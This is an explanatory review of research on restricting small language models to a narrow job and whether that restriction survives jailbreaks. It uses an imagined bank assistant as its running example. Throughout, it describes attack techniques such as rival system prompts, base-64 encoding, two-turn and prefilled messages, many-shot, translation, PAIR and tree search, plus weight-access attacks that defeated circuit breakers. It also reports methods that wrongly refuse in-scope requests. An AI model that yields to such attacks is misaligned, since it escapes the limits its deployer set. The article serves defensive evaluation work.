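# Does training small language models to refuse off-topic requests hold up against jailbreaks?

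## Small models with a narrow job, and what a jailbreak of one is

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, using numerical weights called parameters, which its developers set by training it on a large body of writing. A small language model has relatively few parameters, but the cutoff varies. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, give 5 billion as the usual upper limit but tested models of up to 7 billion. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, count any model under 10 billion as small. A ceiling of about 8 billion would include every small model that either group tested.

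Many organisations give a small language model a single job, such as answering a bank's customers, and want it to decline everything else. The requests it is meant to answer are its scope, and declining any other request is scope refusal. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 imaginary assistants to test whether models stay on topic. One of them, BankHelper, will serve as an example throughout. BankHelper may explain how to check a balance or activate a card, and it may answer general questions about fees and accounts. It must not move money, look up account details or advise on loans and investments. Suppose a bank runs it on a model with 4 billion parameters.

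Suppose a customer asks how to activate a new debit card. That request is in scope, and BankHelper should answer it. Another customer asks how fast a dropped stone is moving after two seconds. This is clearly out of scope, so BankHelper should give its stock reply that it only handles balances, cards and general banking questions. A third customer wants the same physics answer but words the request to read like routine bank business. This is a disguised request, though a person at the bank would easily see through it. Lei and colleagues require their disguised requests to keep the same content, which they define as the minimum information needed to get the same response.

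### Why organisations use small models, and why they restrict them

Organisations use small models mostly to save money and protect privacy. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running language models on an organisation's own servers, estimates the costs for a mid-sized hospital that handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 requests daily. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o for that load would cost $900,000 a year. A server with four A100 chips can handle it and costs $150,000 once. That price excludes electricity and staff, but the server would probably still be cheaper with them included. If an organisation already owns the hardware, each extra query costs little more than the electricity it uses, according to *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025), a paper on using small models to search for intruders in computer networks.

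Running the model in-house also keeps customers' data in-house, which matters especially to banks and hospitals. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) chose a self-hosted model of 3 billion parameters for a chatbot that guides university students through postponing an exam. They mention both privacy and stability. A self-hosted model stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

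None of this matters much if a small model does the job badly, as some do. Cooray and colleagues fine-tuned nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic bank conversations and had people rate the mid-sized models' answers on a five-point scale. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 4.15, close to the 4.19 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and well below the 4.63 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same data averaged only 2.69.

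Without restrictions, a general-purpose model at a bank will also write poems and do physics homework. Deployers object to this for several reasons, not all of which apply equally to a small model. One reason is cost. CX Foundation (2026), a customer-service trade publication, reported that someone had got the restaurant chain Chipotle's support bot to answer coding questions, and warned about the computing bill. Chipotle has called the example fake. A lawyer quoted in Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* did not consider this sort of use hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples at Costco. The computing bill matters to a company that pays a provider by the word, but a bank running a small model on its own server pays almost nothing for a stray physics answer, unless so many people ask that customers have to queue.

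An off-topic answer is as embarrassing from a small model as from a large one. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that the start-up Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's shopping chatbot, which runs on Sierra's software, to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

Liability is probably the weightiest reason, but the argument for it is the loosest. Lei and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour an offer that its chatbot made. Offers to passengers are in scope for an airline's chatbot, so the case shows that a wrong in-scope answer can make a company liable. Lei and colleagues extend the concern to off-topic answers because they believe that a model that cannot turn away an obviously irrelevant question lacks the control needed for complicated policies. They may well be right, but the Air Canada case is not evidence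 for that belief. For a bank, the direct legal risk comes from only one kind of request that BankHelper must refuse, which is for regulated advice, such as where to invest a pension.

### Instructing a model and training it

The easy way to restrict scope is to instruct the model. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before whatever the customer types. BankHelper's system prompt lists what the model may and may not do, supplies the wording of the refusal and gives a few examples. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can still answer the physics question. The instruction not to answer is only text in the model's input, followed by the customer's text, which may contradict it.

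Scope training changes the model's weights. The deployer collects in-scope requests with good answers and out-of-scope requests with refusals, then trains the model further on both. Several training methods exist, and they differ in how well the refusal carries over to unfamiliar requests. A deployer can also keep a system prompt in place, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) did for the models they trained in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. That study, which first circulated in an October 2024 version, introduced the task under the name "scoping".

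Training a model for a job is different from training it to refuse everything else. Cooray and colleagues taught their models how bank staff answer customers, and scored them on qualities such as tone and grasp of the conversation, but not on refusal. If a bank trains its model this way, with no refusals in the data, the model gets better at banking but isn't trained to turn away physics questions.

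Some builders put checks around the model instead. Farinas and colleagues use a filter that looks for suspicious wording before a question reaches the model, plus a rule that returns a standard refusal when a search of the policy documents finds nothing relevant. The rule never triggered in their tests, because they had set the relevance threshold at a similarity score of 0.3 and the lowest score they observed was 0.505. Every question that got past the filter therefore went to the model with six passages attached, even if it had nothing to do with exams. When a system like this refuses, one has to check which part refused before drawing conclusions about the model.

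### The set to refuse is the larger one

Yunis and colleagues give scoping a formal definition. Let Q be the set of all possible queries, D the part of Q that is relevant, and R the set of valid responses. Let ⊥ stand for a rejection, which is not a member of R. A scoped model is then a function f from Q to R ∪ {⊥} such that:

- f(q) ∈ R if q is in D
- f(q) = ⊥ if q is in Q but outside D

The card question is in D, so any valid response satisfies the first line. The plain physics question is outside D, so the only correct output is ⊥. The same is true of the disguised question if we judge it by what the customer is asking for. Yunis and colleagues also require that answers to relevant queries stay good, which the two lines don't cover. If BankHelper learns to turn away physics questions but gets worse at explaining card activation, the scoping has failed.

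The deployer sets the boundary of D, which need not match the topic. For example, BankHelper must refuse to say which loan to take out, even though that is a banking question. Under its system prompt, it should also answer only the banking part of a mixed message, such as one that asks about a card and then about physics. A single ⊥ does not represent this kind of partial answer very well.

Much of the research on refusal concerns harmful requests, which are typically far fewer than the requests a model should answer. Yunis and colleagues note that scoping reverses this. BankHelper should answer questions on a handful of subjects and refuse everything else. No training set can cover every kind of off-topic request, so the model has to learn to refuse kinds it never saw in training.

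Most off-topic requests are also harmless, so the stakes are lower, but this affects judging and training too. To recognize a correct answer about a falling stone as a failure, a judge has to know that a bank's assistant gave it. Scope training also has to undo a habit that earlier training built on purpose, because the model's original developers wanted it to answer such questions well. Refusing harmful requests is usually consistent with that earlier training.

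Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak as getting a model to respond to a malicious question with harmful content, which excludes the disguised physics question. A wider definition fits a narrow assistant better, and counts any method of getting an answer that the model would refuse to give to a plain request. Some requests fall under both definitions. Instructions to build a bomb, for example, are harmful and also outside BankHelper's scope. A model might refuse to give them on either ground, so that refusal alone does little to show whether scope training worked.

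### What to count

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attacked requests that it answers, as judged by a person, another model or a search for stock phrases. Over-refusal means declining requests that the model should answer.

Suppose a tester sends BankHelper 100 questions about cards and balances, 100 plain physics questions, and the same 100 physics questions in disguise. A program that gives the stock refusal to everything would have a 100% refusal rate on the plain physics questions and a 0% attack success rate on the disguised ones. Those are the best possible scores, but the program would be useless because it would also refuse all 100 banking questions. If a study reports only the first two rates, readers can't use them to distinguish a well-trained assistant from a broken one.

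Lei and colleagues handle this by scoring a model with the harmonic mean of two rates, 2AB/(A + B). A is the share of in-scope requests that the model accepts, and B is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-scope requests. The score is zero if either rate is zero, so the program that refuses everything gets 0.

The combined score can make a model look better than it is. In an invented example, BankHelper answers 95% of the in-scope questions and refuses 90% of the plain physics questions but only 20% of the disguised ones. B is then 55 and the combined score is about 70 out of 100, which seems passable even though the assistant answers four out of five disguised requests. The separate rates are therefore more useful than the combined score.

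The attack success rate in this example is 80%, but BankHelper answered 10 of the physics questions when the tester asked them plainly. There was no refusal to break on those questions, so the disguise may account for as few as 70 of the 80 answers. This correction can be large for small models. Wang and colleagues found that 38.1% of their 63 models had attack success rates above 50% on harmful questions asked outright.

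### Three kinds of attacker

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see, change and repeat. BankHelper may be safe enough under one threat model and easy to jailbreak under another.

The weakest attacker is a customer who can only type requests and read the replies, cannot see the system prompt or the weights, and gives up if a request fails. A fixed set of test requests, each sent once, imitates this customer reasonably well. Lei and colleagues' disguised requests are of this kind, except that the model that wrote them could consult the assistant's system prompt. Lei and colleagues call these requests "adaptive", meaning fitted to the assistant's domain. In the stricter sense, an attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it after seeing how the particular target behaves.

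A customer who can retry without limit can mount that stricter kind of attack, and can automate it. Wang and colleagues describe a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies and a judge's verdict. Even simple repetition helps the attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Most deployers would be happy with a 98% refusal rate, but at that rate p is 2%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse the same trick every time, and an attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the formula predicts. Still, a refusal rate measured on single attempts is a poor guide to how well the model will resist a persistent customer. The bank can make retrying harder by capping the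 number of messages or requiring a login.

Some attackers have the model's weights. Security researchers call their attacks white-box, and attacks through the chat window alone black-box. A white-box attacker can compute which changes to a prompt push the model towards answering, or train the refusal away. They can also leave out the system prompt, which the bank's software supplied, and so remove any restriction set by instruction. Running the model on the bank's own server keeps the weights out of customers' reach, while putting it inside a phone app gives customers the weights. Someone who only wants physics answers probably has little reason to attack the model this way, since similar models without the restriction are free to download. A more plausible use for the weights is to work out an attack in private and then try it on the bank's live assistant.

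### The evidence and its gaps

A direct test would train a small model to stay in scope, have a persistent attacker send it disguised requests, and also report how often it refuses requests it should answer. Existing research covers parts of this test. The closest experiments train a model to stay in scope and then attack it, but they are few and narrow. Yunis and colleagues report adversarial results for one model of 7 billion parameters, on standard language tasks rather than customer service. Benchmarks with disguised requests cover many more models, but most of these were only instructed to stay in scope, not trained to. Jailbreak studies such as that of Wang and colleagues cover dozens of small models, but they use harmful requests and models with no narrow job. Checks on whether a jailbroken answer is correct show what the attacker gains, but not how often the model fails to refuse.

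Collections of real attacks record what people try, which may differ from what would work against a scope-trained model. Reports from live systems involve real customers, but the Gap and Chipotle stories describe only a handful of successes and don't include the number of failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from them.

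## Experiments that train a small model to stay in scope and then attack it

The closest thing to a direct test comes from IBM Research. Yunis and colleagues used six methods to restrict small general-purpose models to a narrow job, measured what the models refused, and then attacked one of them, Mistral-7B, with seven kinds of jailbreak. Most of their results cover three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to see whether size matters.

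Yunis and colleagues took most of their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, each with a written instruction and many examples. They sorted these into eight categories: sentiment analysis (such as deciding whether a film review is positive), toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition, dialogue, question answering, and "program execution", in which the model works out the result of a function described in words. They also used GSM8k, a set of maths word problems, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as asking for a recipe.

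In a typical run, the model learns to answer requests from one category and refuse requests from several others. The default training set had 2,048 in-scope requests and 2,048 out-of-scope ones. Testing used 256 new requests from each category, including categories that had supplied no refusals in training, called "unseen kinds" in the results below.

### Six ways to restrict a model

The simplest method is a system prompt that tells the model to answer only requests about the named task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. All the other methods keep this prompt in both training and testing, so these results don't show how well the training would work without it.

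Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the reply it should give. For an in-scope request the target is the dataset's own answer, and for an out-of-scope request it is always the same refusal. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

L_scope = L_gen + λ · L_rej

L_gen is the loss on in-scope requests, L_rej is the loss on out-of-scope ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Yunis and colleagues weight the two equally by setting λ to 1. Both are the standard language-model loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where q is the request and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the target reply. The loss is small when the model gives the target reply a high probability. For BankHelper, training would make the card instructions more likely after the card question and the refusal more likely after the physics question. Like the other training-based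 methods here, this one uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

Direct preference optimization gives the model two replies to each request, one to prefer and one to avoid. After a card question it should prefer the answer to the refusal, and after a physics question the reverse. Write y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the other, p for the model in training and p₀ for the model before training. The standard loss is then:

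−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|q)/p₀(y⁺|q) − log p(y⁻|q)/p₀(y⁻|q) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike fine-tuning, this method shows the model a physics answer as something to avoid.

The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token of the input. For each layer, Yunis and colleagues average the activations over all tokens except the first, scale the average to length 1, and join the results from all layers into one long list. A two-layer network uses this list to accept or reject the request. If it accepts, the language model answers as usual. Training changes only the classifier, which acts as a filter in front of an unchanged model, so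 this isn't scope training in the strict sense. It has an advantage over an ordinary filter because it can use information the model has already computed about the request.

Circuit breakers change the activations themselves. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed the method to stop models from producing harmful content, and Yunis and colleagues adapted it to out-of-scope requests. Write rep₀(q) for the activations of the original model at certain layers when it processes request q, and rep(q) for those of the model in training. The losses are:

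- for in-scope requests, L_gen = ‖rep₀(q) − rep(q)‖²
- for out-of-scope requests, L_rej = max{0, cos(rep₀(q), rep(q))}
- in total, L_scope = α(t) · L_gen + β(t) · L_rej

L_gen keeps the activations for card questions where they were. L_rej turns the activations for physics questions away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. It measures this with a cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The weights α(t) and β(t) change during training. In Zou and colleagues' example schedule, the weight on L_rej starts at full strength and falls to half, while the weight on L_gen rises from zero to half.

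Training with this loss leaves the model unable to respond sensibly to off-topic requests, rather than teaching it to refuse them. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model restricted to sentiment analysis to write a letter to its younger self, the circuit-breaker version repeated "TV" over and over. A bank would need a separate step to detect such output and replace it with a polite reply.

The sixth method is to fine-tune the model and then apply circuit breakers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to do its job and politely refuse off-topic requests. The circuit breakers are meant to stop it from answering off-topic requests it still fails to refuse.

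### What the models refused before any attack

In one test, Yunis and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a fairly broad scope: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, stories and dialogue. They trained it to refuse program execution and maths problems, then also tested it on off-topic requests it hadn't seen in training, which were question answering and Alpaca's general requests. The task score below roughly measures answer quality on the in-scope categories, from 0 to 1.

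| Method | Task score | Refused in-scope requests | Refused trained kinds | Refused unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

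The fine-tuned model did well on the kinds of request it had been trained to refuse, but it refused only 28% of off-topic requests of unseen kinds. The same system prompt without fine-tuning led to 42% being refused, so training seems to have undone some of the prompt's effect. One likely reason is that the training data had six kinds of request to answer and only two to refuse, both mostly about calculation. The rule "refuse calculations and answer everything else" fits those examples as well as the intended rule does, and a model that learned it would still write a recipe. Yunis and colleagues didn't check which rule the model had learned.

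The circuit-breaker model and the probe did much better on unseen kinds, but those averages cover only two categories, and the reported spread around the 79% is 23 points, so I'm not confident that the probe beats circuit breakers.

Both methods also have drawbacks that the last column doesn't show. The probe rejected 19% of the requests it should have accepted. Circuit breakers left the model's mediocre task performance unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, which also teaches the task, raised the task score from 0.25 to 0.46.

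Yunis and colleagues then made maths problems and program execution the in-scope tasks and drew the refusal examples from the six language categories. They tested the same two unseen kinds of request as before. The fine-tuned model now refused 52% of them, up from 28%, while the model with only a system prompt refused 28%, down from 42%. The wider range of refusal examples probably helped fine-tuning, though the in-scope tasks were also narrower. Refusal rates on the unseen kinds were 96% with circuit breakers and 93% with the probe. Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers reached only 64% and also led the model to refuse 26% of in-scope requests, so using two methods together doesn't reliably combine their strengths.

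A cleaner experiment kept the task (sentiment analysis) and the total number of examples fixed, and varied how many categories the refused requests came from. With few categories, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning became much stronger as the categories increased. The number of examples mattered less, and on Mistral-7B most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. For a bank's model, a few hundred refusals spread over physics, poems, recipes and coding would probably help more than thousands about physics.

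Yunis and colleagues also tested a case like BankHelper's loan questions. They allowed a single task within a category, such as summarising news, and trained the model to refuse the rest of that category. When the training data included refusals of these closely related tasks, all the trained methods learned to refuse them. When it didn't, the probe and the two circuit-breaker methods still did fairly well, but fine-tuning did not. A bank that wants loan questions refused should include them in the training data as examples to refuse.

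Results also generally improved with model size across the Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probe did especially poorly on the smaller models, perhaps because they encode information in fewer numbers, which makes it harder for a small classifier to separate.

### Seven attacks on Mistral-7B

For the attacks, Yunis and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three separate jobs: sentiment analysis, summarisation and program execution. Each time, six other categories supplied the refusals, so fine-tuning had the varied data that suits it. The attacker could edit only the user's message and could not touch the system prompt, much like a customer typing into BankHelper's chat window. The attacks were:

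- **Rival system prompt.** The message opens with text in the same format as the deployer's instructions, but it names an out-of-scope task as the permitted one.
- **Encoding.** The attacker writes the request in base-64, a scheme that represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and decodes the reply.
- **Few-shot.** A worked example, consisting of a request and its answer, comes before the real request.
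- **Two-turn.** The conversation starts with an in-scope request and a proper answer, and the out-of-scope request follows.
- **Two-turn with a rival prompt.** This is the same conversation with a rival system prompt at the start of the second turn.
- **Prefilled opening.** The attacker adds the first words of a cooperative reply to the end of the request.
- **Tree search.** A second language model rewrites the request, sees whether the target refused, and develops the more promising versions further.

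Some of these attacks can happen with almost no intent to attack. For example, a customer might ask about a card, get an answer and then ask about physics, which is the two-turn attack. The prefilled opening is also milder than the usual prefilling attack, because the added words are in the user's message, whereas the usual attacker writes the start of the model's own reply.

Tree search is the only one of the seven attacks that adapts to the target, and Yunis and colleagues ran a small version of it because of the cost. The attacking model, another copy of Mistral-7B, wrote two new versions of each surviving prompt in each of two rounds. That makes at most six attempts per request if the search starts from a single prompt, and a determined customer could easily make more.

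The other six attacks change what surrounds the request or how it is encoded, but not its content. None of them rewords a physics question to look like bank business. The tree search might have done this, since the attacking model was free to reword the request, but nobody instructed it to make requests look in scope. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the training holds up against off-topic requests disguised as in-scope ones.

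### Which methods held up

Yunis and colleagues show the attack results in a chart and describe the ranking in words, calling both the system prompt and fine-tuning "quite poor". Fine-tuning failed even with varied refusal data, the condition in which it had done best without attacks. A deployer who tested only plain requests could easily conclude that the fine-tuned model was ready.

Direct preference optimization ranked in the middle. It was third on sentiment analysis, behind the probe and the combination of fine-tuning and circuit breakers, and it did poorly on summarisation. Models trained with it also refused in-scope requests in several tests.

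The probe and the two circuit-breaker methods resisted best, but none was best on every test. On sentiment analysis, the probe and the combined method did very well on the kinds of request seen in training. The probe was weaker on unseen kinds when the attacker used two turns, but it was the best method against tree search. On summarisation, the combined method was best against everything except tree search, where direct preference optimization beat it. On program execution, circuit breakers alone were nearly perfect against the two-turn attack on unseen kinds, while the combined method did slightly worse than direct preference optimization.

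Some of the methods that resisted attacks also refused legitimate requests from ordinary users. The probe tended to refuse in-scope requests, especially on summarisation. On program execution, the original model with its system prompt already refused many requests it should have answered, and circuit breakers preserved this fault. Yunis and colleagues consider the two circuit-breaker methods the best balance, but write that no method came close to perfect.

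This conflicts with their practical advice, which is to use fine-tuning or a probe by default unless the refusal data lacks variety. They recommend this mainly because circuit breakers are hard to tune. Small changes in the number of training steps can change the results dramatically, and the best layers to target differ from model to model. The advice is sensible for a bank whose customers ask plain questions, but on this evidence fine-tuning is a poor default if the bank expects people to attack BankHelper.

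### How far to trust the attack results

The encoding attack seems to have got past every method, but most of the replies didn't answer the request. They decoded to something generic, like a greeting, or were not valid base-64 at all. Because these replies still count as failures to refuse, the refusal rate doesn't show how often an attacker gets a correct answer.

Yunis and colleagues counted refusals by searching for words such as "cannot", "sorry" and "don't" in the first 30 characters of a reply. They had tried language models as judges, including one with 70 billion parameters, and found them much less accurate than the word search. On 90 sample replies, the word search agreed with their own reading. But the word search suits models that always refuse in the same words. If BankHelper replied "I only handle balances, cards and general banking questions", the search would count that as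 an answer.

For circuit breakers, a reply also counted as a refusal if it contained a repeated pattern, because these models tend to break down into repetition. That rule missed one broken reply out of 90 and raised no false alarms. Under attack, it could overcount refusals, because a model that gave the physics answer and then broke down would still count as having refused. The probe is scored by its own accept-or-reject decision, so the comparison between methods partly depends on three different ways of counting refusals.

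The tree search results are the least reliable, because Yunis and colleagues ran it on only 10 requests per category, too few to put much weight on its rankings. The choice of model also limits what the experiment can show, because this 2023 version of Mistral-7B was never very good at refusing. When Zou and colleagues sent it harmful requests with no attack, it complied with 57.8% of them, compared with 12.4% for Llama-3-8B. A newer small model might hold up better after scope training. But the models of 1 and 3 billion parameters were generally harder to restrict even without an attack, and Yunis and colleagues did not test attacks on them.

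### Why fine-tuning might give way

To look for an explanation, Yunis and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's activations at each token of a request before and after training. Fine-tuning and direct preference optimization changed the activations only near the end of the input, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. They suggest that the unchanged parts leave "cracks" that an attacker can exploit, and that a change across the whole input is harder to get around.

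This pattern makes sense given the losses. Fine-tuning rewards the model only for the words of its reply, which begins right after the last token of the request, so a change near that point is enough to produce a refusal. The circuit-breaker loss acts directly on the activations, so we would expect them to change. A refusal that depends on the last few tokens could fail when an attacker adds a cooperative opening there.

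Still, this is a correlation across a handful of methods. Yunis and colleagues didn't, for example, force fine-tuning to change the whole input and check whether the model became more robust. The probe also doesn't fit the simplest version of their account, because it changes none of the activations and yet was among the most robust methods. Like circuit breakers, the probe uses the whole input, so robustness may depend on how much of the request the refusal is based on rather than how much of the model changes during training.

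That would also help explain the probe's trouble with two-turn attacks. The probe averages over tokens, so a long, on-topic exchange about a bank card could outweigh a short physics question at the end. Running the probe on the latest message alone might fix this, but Yunis and colleagues didn't test that.

### What happened to circuit breakers on harmful requests

Part of the case for circuit breakers is their earlier success against harmful requests. Zou and colleagues tested them on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, using the same Mistral-7B model that Yunis and colleagues later attacked. Circuit breakers reduced the share of requests that the model complied with from 76.7% to 9.8%, averaged over ten test conditions, one of which had no attack. The share fell from 95.0% to 4.9% with a prefilled opening, and from 85.8% to 17.5% under a version of tree search.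 The model's score on a general conversation benchmark hardly changed, going from 7.60 to 7.53.

Yunis and colleagues found less impressive results on out-of-scope requests, and suggest that the line between relevant and irrelevant may be less simple than the line between safe and unsafe. That seems plausible. Zou and colleagues reason that a model has to pass through certain internal states to produce harmful content, whatever trick the attacker used, so blocking those states should block all the tricks. Harmful answers may well have enough in common for this to work, but off-topic answers from a banking assistant, such as a recipe, a poem or a physics answer, have little in common except that they aren't about banking.

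Even the results on harmful requests were too optimistic. Zou and colleagues had attacked the circuit-breaker models by adjusting the numerical input that the model receives in place of words, and reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Later in 2024, other researchers made a few simple changes to this type of attack and reached 100%. In a separate check, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5%.

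The attack that reached 100% requires access to the model's weights, because nobody can type such an input into a chat window. The result shows that the harmful content was still in the model and that the original tests underestimated what a capable attacker could do. The attack would matter for BankHelper only if the bank put the model in a phone app. The rise in refusals of harmless prompts is a more immediate worry for most deployers, since it affects ordinary customers.

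### Follow-up work on plain requests

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried several of the same ideas on smaller models, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, in a project that began at an Apart Research hackathon. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and treated science and maths questions as in scope. They measured accuracy instead of refusals and counted a rejected question as wrong, so a well-restricted model should stay accurate in science and maths but lose accuracy in other subjects.

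Fine-tuning hardly restricted the 3-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on out-of-scope humanities questions fell only from 67.0% to 65.8%. A simple probe cut that accuracy to 0.6%, but also lowered accuracy on in-scope questions from 50.7% to 43.5%. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe was just as strict but lowered in-scope accuracy much more, from 38.2% to 20.1%. This fits what Yunis and colleagues found, that probes work less well on smaller models.

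Delcourt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning worked better than prompting, but their figures for the larger model don't support this very well. Prompting that model to reject other subjects lowered its humanities accuracy to 51.5%, a much bigger drop than fine-tuning produced. On the smaller model, fine-tuning worked better in two of the three out-of-scope groups. They wrote code for circuit breakers but published no results from it. Their accuracy figures come from ordinary exam questions, so the study adds evidence about smaller models but not about attacks.

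*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer method to four models that take both images and text, three with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The method first records how a model's activations differ when a refusal follows an out-of-scope question. It then keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to shift the activations that way for out-of-scope questions and leave them unchanged for others.

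With 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope training examples, the add-on usually beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. When biology was the permitted subject, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model called LLaVA-1.5 refused 95% of out-of-scope questions with the add-on, 54% after fine-tuning and none with a prompt alone. With the add-on, it wrongly refused only 0.5% of the biology questions. One part of the training loss, which keeps the changes for in-scope and out-of-scope questions pointing in different directions, was essential. Without it, the model also refused 97% of the biology questions.

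Yang and colleagues describe their method as robust, and it is in the sense that it worked on four models and six subjects. But these comparisons used ordinary test questions that nobody had altered to get past the refusal. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning also did well on plain requests once the refusal data was varied enough, but did poorly under attack. The 95% refusal rate on plain questions is a good reason to test Yang and colleagues' method against attacks next, but it can't replace that test.

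## Experiments that check whether a bypassed refusal yields correct answers

An attacker who gets past a refusal doesn't always get anything useful. When Yunis and colleagues encoded their requests, most of the replies that counted as failures to refuse didn't answer the question. A customer who tricks BankHelper into answering a physics question may get a wrong answer.

To measure how often a bypassed refusal yields a correct answer, a tester needs questions with known answers and a model that refuses them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 models refuse either school maths or biology questions, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. The maths questions came from GSM8K. The biology questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, which the models normally answer without objection.

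This is closer to BankHelper's situation than most jailbreak research is, because the refused maths questions are as harmless as the physics questions BankHelper must refuse. Maths answers are also easy to mark, whereas few people can tell whether a bomb recipe would work.

### How well the models refused before any attack

Nikolić and colleagues restricted the models with either a system prompt telling the model not to answer questions on the subject or supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used about 8,800 examples for maths or 10,000 for biology, with refusals in varied wording. The table gives the share of GSM8K questions that each model refused when asked without a jailbreak.

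| Llama 3.1 model | Instructed to refuse | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 405 billion parameters | 78.3% | – |

The small model gained most from training. With only a system prompt, it answered about three in ten undisguised maths questions. The 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the prompt than with training, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to the varied refusals. They varied the refusals to make the model sound less rigid, and accepted that this might make it a little easier to jailbreak.

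Training the small model to refuse maths didn't make it worse at social science and humanities questions, where it scored 84.6%, compared with 83.6% before training. The version trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition maths, down from 88.5%. So these models learned to refuse one subject while still answering questions on another, at least when the two subjects were very different.

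### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues separate how often an attack gets an answer from how good the answer is. They define:

- JailSucc, the share of attacked questions that the model doesn't refuse
- JailUtil, the share of those unrefused questions that it answers correctly
- BaseUtil, the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the attacker loses:

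JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

Of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model with a system prompt, PAIR reduced accuracy the most. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until a judge decides that the target has complied. The unrestricted model gets 93.9% of GSM8K questions right. PAIR's tax was 91%, so JailUtil, which counts only the questions the model answered, was about 0.939 × (1 − 0.91), or 8.5%.

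The share of all questions that an attacker gets answered correctly is JailSucc multiplied by JailUtil. PAIR would have produced only eight or nine correct answers per hundred questions even if it had bypassed the refusal every time.

Nikolić and colleagues define a successful attack inconsistently. Their written definition requires a correct answer in the prescribed format, but their formula counts anything that isn't a refusal. The formula must be closer to what they did, because if every success were correct by definition, JailUtil would be 100% and the tax could never be positive. They probably counted any final answer in the right format, in which case a reply that starts on the maths but never reaches a number would count as a failed attack.

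Taxes on biology and maths aren't directly comparable either, because a model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a four-option biology test and almost nothing on maths problems. The unrestricted 70-billion-parameter model scores 79.2% on the biology questions, so guessing would give a tax of about 68%. A biology tax of 60% would therefore mean the answers were not much better than guesses.

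### What each kind of attack obtained

Two of the eight attacks served mainly as controls. One added system-prompt instructions that cancelled the refusal, and it fully restored the instructed model's accuracy. The other retrained the model to answer again and restored most of that accuracy. The knowledge was therefore still there, and the large losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves.

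Neither control is open to a customer typing into BankHelper's chat window. Two more attacks search automatically for text that makes the model begin with an agreeable phrase, and the search normally requires running the model oneself. That leaves four attacks that work through ordinary messages:

- **Many-shot.** The attacker puts 50 to 200 examples of answered questions on the forbidden subject before the real question. This largely preserved accuracy, but it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions when the 70-billion-parameter model had a system prompt.
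- **Translation.** The attacker asks in Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. On the hardest competition maths, this cost the same model more than 40% of its accuracy.
- **PAIR.** Besides the 91% tax on school maths, this attack cost more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems.
- **Tree search.** The tax on school maths was among the highest, and on the hardest problems it exceeded 40%.

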